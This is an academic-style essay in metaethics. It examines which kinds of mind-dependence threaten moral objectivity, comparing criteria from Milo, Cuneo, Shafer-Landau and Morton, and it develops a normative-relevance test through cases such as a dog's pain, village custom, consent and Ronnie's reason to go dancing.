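Individuative dependence is the dependence of a thing's boundaries on minds. Page, in *Carving Nature at its Inherent Joints*, defines individuative realism as the thesis that some objects or kinds have boundaries "totally independent of our gerrymandering". He distinguishes individuative independence from ontological, causal and structural independence, which roughly concern whether a thing would exist without minds, whether minds act on it, and whether it would have the same structure without them. Page uses this distinction to defend Richard Rorty, Hilary Putnam and Nelson Goodman, whose critics often accuse them of denying that nature is causally and structurally independent of us. In his view, they deny only that nature comes already divided into individual things.

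A critic can argue that ontological, structural and individuative dependence always go together, at least in the senses that matter for realism. If only somebody's concepts mark off a star from its surroundings, then without those concepts no star exists or has a structure. If the critic is right, an argument that not everything can depend on minds for its existence would also show that not everything can depend on them for its boundaries. Page might answer that something undivided would still exist without us, but he would then have to explain how it could have a structure without having parts.

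The milder forms of individuative dependence don't undermine the objectivity of ethics. If people begin to classify fare-dodging as theft, this changes what the word "theft" covers, but it doesn't make dodging a fare any worse. Williamson's reply to Street relied on the same distinction.

Thompson considers a stronger form in *Mind-Independence, Realism, and Reality*. On this view, some ways of dividing up the world really are better than others, but partly because they are better for us, given our interests and what we want to explain. Sorting things by whether they are green serves us better than sorting them by whether they are "grue", a philosopher's term for things that people observe to be green before some future date or blue after it. Perhaps our interests similarly explain why we group pulling a cat's tail with mocking a stammer and call both cruel. That doesn't threaten objectivity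 as long as something else, such as the suffering involved, explains why these acts are wrong. If our interests also explained why they are wrong, the wrongness would depend on our interests constitutively, which is the relation the banknote illustrates.

### Two kinds of objectivism

Wygoda Cohen's *Mind independence versus mind nongroundedness* (2021) distinguishes between moral standards being grounded in minds and their varying with minds. Moral standards are general requirements, such as the requirement not to be cruel. Mind Nongroundedness Objectivism is the view that no mind grounds these standards. Mind Independence Objectivism is the view that they hold independently of any mind. Wygoda Cohen thinks earlier writers overlooked this distinction, and that it makes sense of two otherwise puzzling positions, Korsgaard's voluntarism and David Wiggins's sensible subjectivism.

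According to Enoch's realism, moral standards neither come from minds nor change with them. Relativism denies both claims if it holds that each culture's attitudes make its own standards correct.

As Baker explains it, Korsgaard denies that values are facts that exist apart from minds, but she tries to show that anyone who values anything incurs moral obligations by doing so. If she is right, moral standards are grounded in the wills of agents and yet do not vary with what those agents value, which is a kind of independence without nongroundedness. The independence may not be complete, because a world in which nobody valued anything would presumably contain no obligations. Whether it is complete depends largely on whether "independently of any mind" means "whatever minds are like" or "even if there were no minds". Hopster's *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (2017) develops a related antirealist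 account, on which morality owes its objectivity to our attitudes and what matters is that moral standards hold across standpoints.

Wiggins's sensible subjectivism holds that values and the sentiments that respond to them are made for each other, and that neither comes first. On a natural reading, this means that the sentiments don't ground the values, but the values still depend on them, because we can't make sense of either without the other.

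Robust realists need nongroundedness, at least with respect to attitudes for or against things. Cuneo requires an explanation free of stances, including counterfactual attitudes, and Ruth's standards fail this requirement however constant God may be. Thomas can meet it, even though he believes that God approves of all and only good things. A realist does not need independence in the sense that rules out any such match between goodness and a mind.

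Variation can still be evidence of constitutive dependence. If a moral standard changed whenever people changed their minds about it, the obvious explanation would be that their attitudes ground the standard.

A defender of Korsgaard could reply that her view still provides most of what people wanted from objectivity. Everyone could overlook what their own values commit them to, and those commitments would survive a change in what people value. They would also bind everyone except a person who values nothing, and Baker agrees that Korsgaard cannot answer that person. He doubts that her argument works even for everyone who does value something. If he is right, her view has a problem with authority, but the problem comes from a gap in the argument and not simply from the standards having their source in minds.

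### The same relation in all seven cases

The table applies counterfactual dependence and grounding to the seven cases, taking Custom in its threatening sense.

| Case | Would the verdict change with the mental state? | Does the mental state help to ground the verdict? | First impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | Usually, unless the kick is wrong for another reason too | Yes | Harmless |
| Intention | Usually | Yes | Harmless |
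| Consent | Usually, but not in some emergencies | Yes | Harmless |
| Custom | Yes | Yes | Harmful |
| Divine love | Not if the gods could not love otherwise | Yes | Harmful |
| Ronnie | Yes, unless he has another reason to go | Yes | Disputed |
| Ideal observer | Not with any actual person's approval | Yes, through an approval that may be merely hypothetical | Disputed |

Most of the cases involve causes, but these don't affect the verdicts. Anger may have led someone to kick the dog, and Ronnie may like dancing because his mother did. Moral facts can also depend causally on custom without any threat to their objectivity. If a culture's disapproval leads people to shun a woman's children when she remarries, remarrying might be wrong because it harms the children. The disapproval is an earlier cause of that harm, and even someone who thinks the culture badly mistaken could agree that the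 harm counts.

On the reading that threatens objectivity, the disapproval itself makes the act wrong. But the dog's pain also makes it wrong to kick the dog. Both are cases of constitutive dependence, so a criterion that treated all such dependence as undermining objectivity would count against Pain as well as Custom.

One proposal is that dependence on minds undermines objectivity when mental facts fully ground a moral fact, but not when they only partly ground it. Simple utilitarians pose a difficulty for this proposal, because they think that happiness fully explains rightness. One could answer that happiness makes an act right only together with the principle of utility, which is not a mental fact. Morton objects that, according to the principle, happiness is the full explanation. If the principle were also part of the explanation, it would be false unless it included itself in the explanation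 it gives, and he finds it implausible that all moral principles implicitly refer to themselves.

The proposal also counts too many views as harmless to objectivity. A relativist might think that an act is wrong partly because her culture condemns it and partly because someone did it in public. The second condition isn't mental, so the proposal would count her view as harmless, but her view hardly makes wrongness more objective than the view that condemnation is enough.

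A subtler proposal distinguishes normative grounding, by which pain makes a kick wrong, from metaphysical grounding, by which being red makes a shirt coloured. Whether this helps depends on what makes moral principles true. Without this or a similar distinction, pain and disapproval stand in the same relation to wrongness, so the difference between Pain and Custom must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the kind of mental state involved or in whose state it is.

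## Which mental states matter, and whose

The wrongness of kicking a dog might depend on the dog's pain or on a culture's disapproval, but only the disapproval is a stance on whether kicking dogs is wrong. Many realists therefore say that dependence on minds undermines objectivity only when it is dependence on stances. Another proposal is that objectivity depends on whose mental state is involved, since the pain is the victim's and the disapproval is other people's.

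### Independence from stances

Some realists require less than independence from stances. On one definition, moral facts need only be independent of our evidence for them, so that an act could be wrong even if nobody had any reason to think so. Milo (1995), in *Contractarian Constructivism*, objects that crude subjectivism meets this requirement. Even if a thing is good for someone just because he desires it, whether he desires it is still a fact that other people can find out or get wrong. David Brink, who defined realism in terms of evidence, admitted that his definition wasn't sufficient but said that every further condition he could find seemed ad hoc.

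Milo calls moral facts *weakly* mind-dependent if the states of affairs that constitute them include mental states as essential components. He calls them *strongly* mind-dependent if they supervene on other facts only because someone has, or under ideal conditions would have, a belief or attitude about those other facts. (Moral facts supervene on other facts if there can be no moral difference without some difference in the others.) For Milo, a stance is such a belief or attitude, and a fact is stance-independent if it is not strongly mind-dependent. He thinks a robust form of realism is compatible with weak dependence but not with strong dependence.

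In Pain, the dog's suffering is part of what makes the kick wrong, so the wrongness is weakly mind-dependent. It need not be strongly mind-dependent, because a realist can say that the suffering counts against the kick whatever anyone thinks about it. In Custom, on the reading that threatens objectivity, the act is wrong only because the culture disapproves of it, so its wrongness is strongly mind-dependent.

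Milo thinks that an act is wrong if rational people, choosing rules for their life together under ideal conditions, would prohibit it. This makes moral facts depend on stances, so he is not a robust realist. He still calls these facts objective, because the choosers must be impartial and because we can be wrong about what they would choose. But he grants that moral facts are less objective than scientific facts, which hold even if everyone would prefer otherwise.

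Other philosophers draw roughly the same line but name different mental states. Enoch speaks of attitudes in general, while Street speaks of a person's values or evaluative judgments. Morton treats these proposals as versions of one schema, Kinds Matter, on which normative facts are mind-dependent just when mental states of some particular kind K asymmetrically ground them. Each philosopher specifies K differently.

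Shafer-Landau's formulation is about moral standards rather than particular acts. As Morton reports it, a standard is stance-dependent if ratification from within some perspective makes it true. This perspective need not be human, whereas elsewhere Shafer-Landau denies only that moral truths depend on what any human being thinks of them. Someone who believed that the gods' love makes acts pious could agree with that denial. According to the publisher's description of his *Moral Realism*, he also denies that moral principles are true because of ratification from an ideal standpoint or because of an actual or hypothetical consensus. So he would count both Divine love and Ideal observer as stance-dependent.

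For Cuneo, a fact is stance-independent if at least one full metaphysical story about it mentions no stance, actual or counterfactual. Suppose that burning down a barn is wrong because it kills the horses inside, and also because the village forbids arson. If the deaths alone are enough to make it wrong, its wrongness is stance-independent, even though another story mentions what the village forbids. Cuneo also requires only that a range of moral facts be stance-independent, so he can allow that some are not.

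A full story of this kind may be hard to imagine, since one can always ask why killing horses is wrong. In *The Moral Universe*, Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau answer that the moral status of some types of act, such as harming people simply because of how they look, is part of what those acts are. If wrongness is part of such an act's nature, an explanation of why the act is wrong can end there, without appealing to anybody's attitudes. A constructivist, who thinks that moral facts result from attitudes or choices, will ask why the act has that nature and may suspect that attitudes are part of the answer.

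### What the stance is about

Consent is a problem for some of these formulations, because the patient's agreement is an attitude towards the very surgery it makes permissible. The permission to operate seems to be strongly mind-dependent by Milo's definition, and it seems to fail Cuneo's test because a full explanation of why the surgeon may operate has to mention the patient's agreement. A realist could accept this result, since she only needs some moral facts to be stance-independent. But she would then be putting an ordinary medical permission in the same class as the verdicts of Custom.

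Shafer-Landau's formulation avoids this problem. The patient agrees to an operation, not to the rule that surgeons need consent, and that rule would apply to her surgeon even if she thought it was silly. Her attitude is about the act, but the attitudes that seem to threaten objectivity are about the moral question itself. Some definitions of realism include this restriction. Turan (2022) defines it as the view that some moral statements are true independently of our attitudes *toward them*. Warenski, in *Defending Moral Mind-Independence*, says that judging something wrong does not make it wrong. A patient's agreement does not threaten objectivity on either definition.

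Other wordings are much broader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normativity frames mind-independence as the question of whether the normative obtains independently of what anyone thinks or feels. Read literally, this counts Pain as a threat, because the dog feels the kick. Hopster compares moral facts, as realists see them, with the fact that the earth goes round the sun, which is independent of what any agent thinks or feels *about it*. The words "about it" limit the test to attitudes toward the fact itself, so Pain is no longer a threat.

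The table shows how four versions of the condition classify three of the cases.

| Moral facts must not depend on | Pain | Consent | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| what anyone thinks or feels | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| any attitude, whatever it is about | Harmless, if pain is not itself an attitude | Harmful | Harmful |
| a judgment that the act is wrong or permissible | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful, if disapproving is a way of judging |
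| someone's ratification of a moral standard | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful, if approval makes the culture's standards true |

The ratification condition fits first impressions best, but a relativist may be able to satisfy it. She could hold that the rule "do what your culture approves of" never changes and that nobody's approval makes it true. To say what is wrong with this, we would have to know more about what makes moral standards true, and we can't learn that from a list of mental states.

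### Whether the definition should decide who is a realist

Morton objects that every version of Kinds Matter settles by definition whether utilitarians are realists. If K includes the happiness that utilitarians care about, all utilitarians believe in mind-dependent moral facts. If it doesn't, none of them do so simply by being utilitarians. Morton rejects both results because he thinks utilitarianism should leave the question open. He adds that choosing a peculiar K that included only some kinds of happiness wouldn't help, because utilitarianism would still settle whether each moral fact is mind-dependent.

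The objection is clearest when K is desire. Suppose one utilitarian thinks happiness is a pleasant feeling, and another thinks it is getting what you want. Both are sure that maximising happiness would be right even if everyone thought otherwise. If only dependence on desires undermines objectivity, the first is a robust realist and the second is not. It seems strange that a disagreement about the nature of happiness should decide whether their ethics is objective.

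The same difficulty can arise over pain. Someone might think that a sensation counts as pain only because the creature that has it dislikes it. Dislike is an attitude, so if K includes all attitudes, Pain threatens objectivity. We would then have to settle a question in the philosophy of mind before we could say whether it is an objective fact that kicking dogs is wrong.

Milo's definition is less vulnerable to the objection than a simple list would be. He describes two kinds of hedonistic utilitarian, both of whom identify happiness with pleasure and the absence of pain. The first says that failing to maximise pleasure is wrong because an ideal observer would disapprove of it. The second says that the connection between wrongness and lost pleasure is part of the natural order, whoever approves or disapproves. Both condemn the same acts and cite the same pains, but only the first makes moral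 facts strongly mind-dependent. Milo leaves open the question that Morton wants left open because he considers what connects pain with wrongness as well as which mental states are involved. Morton's own proposal, about the grounds of moral principles, is similar in this respect.

### The significance question

Morton's deeper objection would apply even to a list that classified every case correctly. Suppose someone listed every mental state that would make a moral fact seem mind-dependent if the fact depended on it, and called the list K. Nobody could produce a counterexample to K, because any state that would supply one is already on it. But K wouldn't answer what Morton calls the *significance question*, which is what it is about these states that makes dependence on them special. In the same way, an accurate list of the mushrooms that have killed people wouldn't explain what makes a mushroom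 poisonous.

He thinks the question is just as pressing for ordinary kinds of mental state, such as belief. He asks why it should be a controversial metaethical view that an act is wrong because I think it's wrong, but not that it's wrong because I want it to be wrong. He sees no answer for belief or any other kind of state.

But his example suggests one. Both views sound controversial, and in both I have already taken a side on whether the act is wrong. A realist could therefore say that stances are special because they are views on the very question the moral fact is supposed to settle. If my judging an act wrong makes it wrong, I cannot be mistaken about the act, just as the approving society could not be. The dog's pain is not a view about the ethics of kicking, so everyone, perhaps even the dog's owner, can be mistaken about whether the kick is wrong.

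The philosopher Sharon Rawlette similarly distinguishes dependence on experiences from judgment-dependence. In a passage from her book *The Feeling of Value*, quoted in the blog post *Objectivity vs Subjectivity* (2025), she declines to call moral facts mind-independent, because her realism is based on the intrinsic value and disvalue of certain experiences. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Debate* on whether morality is objective makes a similar point about someone who hits a baby with a hammer. Neither the attacker's approval nor society's settles whether this is wrong. The baby's own negative reaction may be part of what makes it wrong, but that reaction is different from somebody's "higher-level beliefs about the act".

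The same contributor mentions a case that makes the reply less convincing. In a school debating competition, the judges' view of who debated best settles who wins, yet who won is an objective fact. Winning is not a moral fact, but ethics has similar cases. If hosts think it wrong to keep shoes on in their house, their thinking so may make it wrong, without any threat to objectivity.

The reply also counts as harmless some views that most philosophers would consider a threat to objectivity. Ronnie's love of dancing is not an opinion about what he has reason to do. If only opinions about reasons could undermine the objectivity of reasons, then Schroeder's theory that desires explain all of our reasons would be no threat, although it is one of the standard examples of a theory that is. A philosopher might also say that an act is wrong just because the members of a culture feel revulsion at it,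 even if they don't judge it wrong. This view seems to make wrongness depend on minds just as much as an appeal to their judgments would.

The realist could extend her reply to likes, dislikes and feelings of revulsion, on the ground that they are at least for or against something. This deals with Ronnie and the disgusted culture. But the patient's agreement is also in favour of something, so the extended reply makes Consent a threat. It may also make Pain one, if pain involves dislike.

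So the reply only partly succeeds. It explains why a judgment can't be mistaken if it settles whether it is itself correct. But the hosts' judgment isn't decisive, since a guest may keep his shoes on if there is broken glass on the floor. The revulsion is decisive, according to the philosopher who appeals to it, even though it is not a judgment. A mental state's role in the explanation seems to be what matters, and states of the same kind can play different roles.

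### Whose mental state it is

Morton also considers a schema he calls Agents Matter, according to which normative facts are mind-dependent just when the mental states of certain agents, but not of others, asymmetrically ground them. Everyone agrees that hurting you is wrong because of the pain it causes you. It would be much more surprising if it were wrong because of some mental state of mine. Perhaps, then, dependence on a mind undermines objectivity only when that mind is the agent's own.

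This version has a ready answer to the significance question. It is natural to think that what I ought to do should depend on what I am like, and that a reason unconnected with anything I care about would be alien to me. Morton thinks this idea has motivated many reasons internalists, who hold that a person's reasons depend on their own motivations, and that it may also explain the appeal of Schroeder's theory. The idea may show why someone would want my reasons to depend on my mind, but it doesn't show why that dependence would make them less objective, which is what the realist needs to show.

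One of Morton's several counterexamples is a duty not to shoot myself in the foot. If I have this duty, it is because of the pain I would feel. The duty depends on the agent's own mental states, but it seems no less objective than my duty not to shoot you in the foot. Someone who doubts that we have duties to ourselves can replace the duty with a reason of self-interest.

He also imagines a world with only one creature capable of happiness. According to utilitarianism, everything she ought to do depends on her own mental states. If dependence on the agent's mind undermined objectivity, utilitarian ethics would not be objective in her world. If a rabbit were then born there, some of what she ought to do would depend on how the rabbit feels, and on this view those duties would be objective. But the principle of utility is the same before and after the rabbit's birth, so it is hard to believe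 that the birth could affect whether ethics is objective.

Another of Morton's examples is the view that only the agent's intentions determine whether an act is right. This view may be wrong, but a person can hold it without thinking morality is a matter of opinion. The same point applies to Intention, where the lie is wrong because of what the liar himself means to do.

In all these cases, the agent's own mental states matter and objectivity seems unthreatened. In Custom, a counterexample of the opposite sort, the wrongness is mind-dependent but need not depend on any mental state of the agent, who may not even know what her neighbours think. Morton concludes that Agents Matter can answer the significance question only if it misclassifies some cases.

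Changing whose mental states count doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that wrongness fails to be objective only when it depends on the mental states of the appraiser, the person judging the act. This would count against the subjectivist who says that an act is wrong just because the appraiser disapproves of it. But it would also count against the objectivity of ordinary wrongs, since victims judge acts too. A patient who complains that her dentist was needlessly rough is an appraiser, and the roughness was wrong partly because it hurt her. Suppose instead that dependence on a community's mental states undermines objectivity. A town's grief may make it wrong to bulldoze the town's cemetery, and this seems as harmless to objectivity as any other dependence on suffering.

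Dependence on a victim's mental states usually doesn't undermine objectivity, as in Pain, but sometimes it does. Someone might claim that an insult is wrong only because the person insulted judges it to be wrong, and that nothing else explains why his judgment settles the matter. On this view, he could not be mistaken about whether the remark was wrong, even if it was a compliment he had misheard.

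If we combined the two schemas and said that only an appraiser's judgments undermine objectivity, Custom would be compatible with objectivity whenever the appraiser came from somewhere else. An anthropologist might report that remarriage is wrong in a village simply because the villagers condemn it, without condemning it herself. The wrongness she reports would not depend on her own judgment of remarriage, but it would still depend on what the villagers think.

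### Too much independence, and too little

Even an objective morality would depend in some ways on what people are like. We ought to feed infants because they get hungry, and we ought to keep a friend's secret partly because she wants us to. So although every list seems to leave out some threat, a realist who required independence from everything about us would be requiring too much. But a condition loose enough to allow every dependence of this sort may also allow views such as crude subjectivism, as the definition in terms of evidence did. The condition has to let morality depend on our needs and wishes without letting those wishes determine what morality requires.

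Morton argues that no criterion can do this by considering only which mental states are among the grounds of a moral fact. His argument covers Kinds Matter, Agents Matter, and the proposal that mental states must be the full grounds. Suppose a normative fact is mind-dependent when desires ground it, and a philosopher holds that every good act is good because of someone's desires. This philosopher must still allow everyday explanations such as "it was good of him to come, because he had promised". If the promise fully explains why it was good of him to come, then nobody's desires explain it, and the philosopher's theory is false. For any theory that bases moral facts on mental states, we could find a similar remark that leaves those states out. Everyday remarks would then show that no moral facts are mind-dependent, and Morton thinks a definition of mind-dependence shouldn't make such theories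 so easy to refute.

Morton acknowledges that the argument assumes that the promise fully explains why it is good to come, and that the same fact doesn't have two full explanations. The desire theorist can deny this. She might say that the promise is only part of the explanation and that people's desire for promises to be kept is the rest. Or she might say that the promise makes it good to come, while the desire explains why promises count in favour of anything. On this second answer, the promise and the desire play different roles in the explanation, and we could not tell which role a mental state plays just from what kind of state it is or who has it.

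## Normative relevance and the facts that confer it

A promise might make it good to come to a party, while people's desires might explain why promises matter at all. If so, objectivity may depend on the role a mental fact plays in the explanation, rather than on what kind of mental fact it is or whose mind it concerns.

A right-maker is a fact that itself counts for or against an act, such as the pain the act causes. A relevance-conferring fact explains why some other fact counts for or against an act. On the normative relevance criterion, dependence on a mental fact is harmless to objectivity when that fact is itself a right-maker, and undermines objectivity when the fact only makes something else relevant. A dog's pain counts against kicking it, so dependence on the pain is harmless. If the pain counted against the kick only because we disapprove of causing pain, the kick's wrongness would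 depend on our disapproval, which would undermine its objectivity.

This criterion is reconstructed from distinctions that Jonathan Dancy and Mark Schroeder drew for other purposes, Dancy to argue that morality can do without principles and Schroeder to defend the view that desires explain all our reasons. Morton comes close to the criterion when he interprets Hamlet's remark that thinking makes things good or bad. On Morton's reading, a Dr Pepper is good because it is sweet, not because of a thought, but sweetness makes drinks good only because Hamlet thinks it does.

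### Favouring and enabling

Suppose a woman needs help and you are the only other person around. Discussing this example of Dancy's, Vorobej reports that only her need favours helping her. The fact that nobody else is around may make her need more pressing for you, but it isn't a separate reason to help. If she needed nothing, being alone with her would give you no reason to do anything.

Other facts determine whether something counts at all. In *Ethics without principles*, an interview in the magazine 3:AM, Dancy describes an enabler as a fact that lets another feature make an act wrong "without itself counting against the action". In his best-known example, the fact that you promised to do something favours doing it. The fact that nobody forced you to promise is an enabler, because a forced promise would not favour doing it. But it would be odd to list that fact among your reasons for keeping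 your word.

Dancy uses enablers to argue against moral principles. If a feature makes acts wrong only when an enabler is present, the principle that all acts with that feature are wrong is false, and he denies that we can repair it by adding the enabler. One can accept the distinction between enablers and the features that make acts wrong without accepting his conclusion about principles.

In *Normative Explanation and Justification*, Väyrynen suggests a way to recognise right-makers. He argues that a complete explanation of why a normative fact holds must identify features that go at least some way towards justifying an action or attitude. For example, "I promised" goes some way towards justifying a long drive on a Sunday, but "nobody threatened me" does not.

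However, enabling is too weak a relation for the criterion. A promise may count only if the person who made it understood what she was promising, and her understanding is a mental fact. No realist would worry about this, because her understanding is a condition for the promise to count but hardly explains why promises matter. Dependence seems threatening when an attitude explains why something matters, and Schroeder gives desires that role.

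### Desires in the background

Schroeder (2010), in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, contrasts Ronnie with Bradley, who can't stand dancing and so has no reason to go to the party. We know nothing else about the two men, so something in their psychologies must explain the difference. Schroeder generalises from this case to the Humean Theory of Reasons, according to which the psychological feature that explains Ronnie's reason also explains, in the same way, every reason that anyone has.

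The theory does not require a particular account of how Ronnie's psychology explains his reason. On Schroeder's own account, a desire explains it as a background condition. Gregory (2011), in *Slaves of the Passions?*, says that a background condition explains why something else is a reason without being a reason itself. So Ronnie's reason is just that there will be dancing, and his desire explains why this is a reason for him.

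This helps Schroeder answer a familiar objection to theories like his. Someone who is reasoning well should be thinking about her reasons. If those reasons were facts about her own desires, a woman deciding whether to visit a friend in hospital should be thinking about what she wants, which seems self-centred. If her desires are only background conditions, she can think about her friend's illness instead.

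Gregory doubts that this removes the problem. Background conditions affect what reasons we have, so it must at least be permissible to think about them. The visitor could then properly check whether she has a suitable desire before treating her friend's illness as a reason to visit. That seems nearly as self-absorbed as counting the desire among her reasons.

His objection is about deliberation, but it also suggests why relevance-conferring attitudes might undermine objectivity. If the illness matters only because of what the visitor wants, then a visitor without that desire overlooks nothing by staying at home. Similarly, if pain mattered only because people disapproved of causing it, a society that stopped disapproving would not be overlooking the importance of pain, because pain would no longer be important. The dog's pain, by contrast, doesn't determine what matters. The criterion therefore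 has an answer to Morton's significance question, unlike a list of mental states.

### Removing the attitude

To test whether an attitude makes a fact normatively relevant, we can imagine that the fact holds without the attitude and ask whether the fact would still count toward making an act right.

In Pain, the fact proposed as making the kick wrong is that it hurts the dog. If nobody disapproved of hurting dogs any more but the kick hurt just as much, a realist would say that the pain still counted against the kick, so our disapproval is not what makes it count. She can therefore accept that the wrongness depends on pain but deny that it depends on disapproval, although both are mental. We can't run the same test on the pain, because removing it would remove the fact whose relevance we are testing.

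The test distinguishes two readings of Custom that can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a village disapproves of widows who remarry. On the threatening reading, if we take away the disapproval and hold a widow's remarriage fixed, nothing counts against her remarrying. On the harmless reading, the candidate right-maker is the harm her children suffer when the villagers shun them, which would still count if the villagers shunned them out of mere habit, without disapproving of anything.

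The test concerns what a theory implies, which may differ from what we believe. We may be sure that cruelty would still be wrong if everybody approved of it, but the question is whether a given theory allows us to say so. The test is only a way of finding out what explains what, and it doesn't help when we cannot remove an attitude even in imagination. The approval of the God whom Ruth and Thomas believe in is necessary, so we have to ask directly whether it explains why kindness counts in favour of an act.

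Choosing the candidate is also difficult. Suppose a sensation is painful only because the creature that has it dislikes it. If the candidate is the bare sensation, removing the dislike makes it normatively irrelevant, so the dislike appears to confer relevance. If the candidate is the dog's suffering, the dislike is part of it. A realist can say that the bare sensation never made the kick wrong, since a dog that didn't mind the sensation would have no grounds for complaint. That seems right about dogs, but it means we need to know what the right-maker is before we can use the test.

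### Consent and promises

The fact that an act involves cutting someone open normally counts against it. If the patient has agreed to an operation, that fact doesn't count against the act, or at least not in the same way. So the patient's agreement affects whether another fact counts. The agreement itself is hardly a reason to operate, since no surgeon removes a healthy appendix merely because the patient agrees. As it stands, the criterion classifies Consent with the threatening reading of Custom, and almost no realist would accept that.

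Promises raise the same difficulty. Suppose you promise your daughter that you will wear green shoelaces to her match. The colour of your shoelaces now matters morally, but only because of the promise, which involves your intentions and her understanding of them. McKeever and Ridge point out in *Turning on Default Reasons* that even a Kantian can accept such cases, since a promise can be about anything. They are arguing against particularists such as Dancy, who doubt that morality has general principles, but the example is just as awkward for anyone who identifies the kind of mind-dependence that undermines objectivity by whether it makes other things relevant.

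A realist might include the mental fact in the right-maker. She could say that cutting someone open *without her agreement* is what counts against the operation, and that keeping a promise is what counts in favour of wearing green shoelaces. But a relativist can likewise say that remarrying in a village that disapproves of it is what counts against remarrying. If we can redescribe right-makers whenever we like, Custom becomes harmless to objectivity too.

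A patient's agreement plausibly makes a difference because people have authority over their own bodies. This principle also explains why the surgeon's enthusiasm doesn't matter and why we need permission to cut a stranger's hair. It would apply even to a patient who had never heard of it, and in a hospital where nobody believed it. For promises, the principle might be that we shouldn't let down people we have invited to rely on us. On the threatening reading of Custom, no such principle explains why the village's disapproval matters.

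We can therefore refine the criterion. An attitude can make a fact normatively relevant without undermining objectivity if a further principle that does not itself rest on attitudes explains why the attitude has this effect. This also covers the hosts who object to shoes, because the respect that guests owe them explains why their objection matters.

Fogal's *Varieties of Normative Explanation* describes explanations with the structure the refinement needs. If Billy kicks a cat for fun, his act is wrong because he kicked a cat, and the principle that kicking cats for fun is wrong connects the two facts. We seldom mention the principle because we take it for granted, but we can explain it in turn by the facts that kicking cats harms sentient creatures and that harming sentient creatures is wrong. To apply the refinement, we follow explanations like this one beyond the particular act to see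 whether they reach an attitude.

Some commitments may be harder to accommodate. Ruth Chang calls what makes a fact a reason the source of that reason, and she defends "hybrid voluntarism", the view that our own will is the source of some reasons but not others. She thinks this helps explain commitment in personal relationships. When you commit yourself to someone, that person's interests may become reasons for you in a way that they weren't before. A realist could explain this by a general principle about honoring commitments to people. But if the will is the source of these reasons, no further principle explains them, and they are not objective by the refined criterion. A realist who holds only that some normative facts are objective can accept this.

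### Disapproval as the only thing that counts

The threatening reading of Custom assumes that disapproval makes the fact that an act is a remarriage count against it. A subjectivist can instead say that her neighbours' disapproval is itself the wrong-making fact. On her view, the disapproval is the only thing that counts against remarriage, just as the pain may be the only thing that counts against a kick. Removing the disapproval then removes the proposed wrong-making fact, so the test can't show that disapproval confers relevance on any other fact. Her view therefore doesn't threaten objectivity by the original criterion.

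Gideon Rosen put a similar case to Morton. Suppose that acts are pious because the gods love them, and that nothing explains why the gods' love has this effect. Piety still seems to depend on the gods' minds just as much, even though their love is itself what makes acts pious.

A critic could deny that the subjectivist's candidate is a right-maker. If Väyrynen is right, a right-maker has to go some way towards justifying something, and the critic may say that the village's disapproval does nothing to justify leaving a widow on her own. The subjectivist can reply that, on her view, it does. Disapproval does sometimes seem to justify a little, as when the hosts object to shoes. The critic and the subjectivist then disagree about ethics, and we can't use that disagreement to decide whether her view makes ethics objective unless we have already rejected her view.

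Morton responds that the piety theory, taken at face value, rules out the everyday explanation that Euthyphro's act was impious because he was prosecuting his own father. Morton therefore prefers to read the theory as a claim about kinds of act. On this reading, respecting one's parents makes an act pious, and the gods' love explains why it does. The gods' love then confers relevance, and the theory no longer passes the test.

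That may be what most people who say such things have in mind, but a stubborn subjectivist can mean them literally. She can still explain the everyday remark that Euthyphro's act is impious because he is prosecuting his father. On her view, the act offends the gods because he is prosecuting his father, and it is impious because it offends them. The remark is then true in the way that "the window broke because of the storm" is true when the storm threw a branch at the window.

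A realist could instead accept that such a view is compatible with objectivity. McGinn, in *Are There Subjective Reasons?*, gives a parallel. If you prefer tea, everyone has a reason to offer you tea rather than coffee. McGinn concludes that this reason is objective, since it applies to everyone even though it depends on your preference. Someone might similarly believe that everyone has a duty not to offend the community they live in, whether or not the community recognises the duty. Villagers who thought their feelings made no moral difference would then be mistaken. This ethic is far too deferential, but it can be wrong about what is right without making right and wrong matters of opinion.

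The reformer who says that remarriage is permissible would still be wrong until her neighbours changed their minds, so part of the worry about error remains. But the villagers could all be mistaken about whether their disapproval matters, which is an important question. Whether that is enough to answer the worry depends on why people have a duty to defer to their community. If the duty holds only because communities approve of deference, the villagers have no more room for error than before.

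### Three accounts of Ronnie's reason

Ronnie seems to be the simplest case, but philosophers disagree about what his reason is. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Slaves of the Passions* notes that several things could explain why Ronnie has a reason that Bradley lacks, although the plausible candidates all involve Ronnie's psychology. On Schroeder's account, the reason is that there will be dancing. If we hold the dancing fixed and remove Ronnie's desire, he has no reason to go, so the desire confers relevance. By the original criterion, this dependence undermines objectivity.

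Other philosophers say that Ronnie's reason is that he will enjoy himself. In *Pain for objectivists*, Sobel (2005) discusses T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit, who base reasons of taste on pleasure and pain rather than on desire. Gregory similarly says that only pleasant or unpleasant states may explain such reasons, and that there is nothing wrong with thinking about those states. Someone deciding whether to ride a rollercoaster can sensibly ask how exhilarating it will be. On this account, Ronnie's enjoyment is a right-maker, like the dog's pain, and is harmless by the criterion.

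The two accounts give different results if Ronnie wants to dance but won't enjoy it because of a sprained ankle, or if Bradley would enjoy the party once he got there. If enjoyment is what counts, Bradley has a reason he doesn't know about, and he could be wrong to think that the party has nothing to offer him. But the accounts differ less if enjoying a sensation consists in liking it, as Parfit thought. Ronnie's enjoyment would then include an attitude, and we would again have to decide whether the attitude is part of what counts or explains why the sensation counts.

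Sobel concludes that Scanlon and Parfit have not given a plausible alternative to basing reasons of taste on desires. In *The Case for Stance-Dependent Reasons*, Sobel (2019) gives several examples, including a woman whose favourite whisky is Lagavulin and another who prefers flannel pyjamas to cotton ones. Each has a reason to choose what she prefers. Sobel argues that any account of our reasons that leaves out what we favour is implausible, at least in matters of mere taste. Strangely, the original criterion's verdict on these cases depends on how we describe them. If the preference is itself the reason, the criterion counts the dependence as harmless, even though Sobel is defending dependence on stances. If the preference explains why the pyjamas' being flannel is a reason to choose them, the criterion counts the dependence as undermining.

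The oddity disappears if we return from Ronnie's case to Schroeder's generalisation, which is what people dispute. A realist can say that everyone has a reason to do harmless things they enjoy or want to do, and that this principle doesn't rest on anybody's attitudes. By the refined criterion, Ronnie's case then doesn't threaten objectivity on any of the three accounts. The Humean theory, which allows no such principle, does threaten objectivity.

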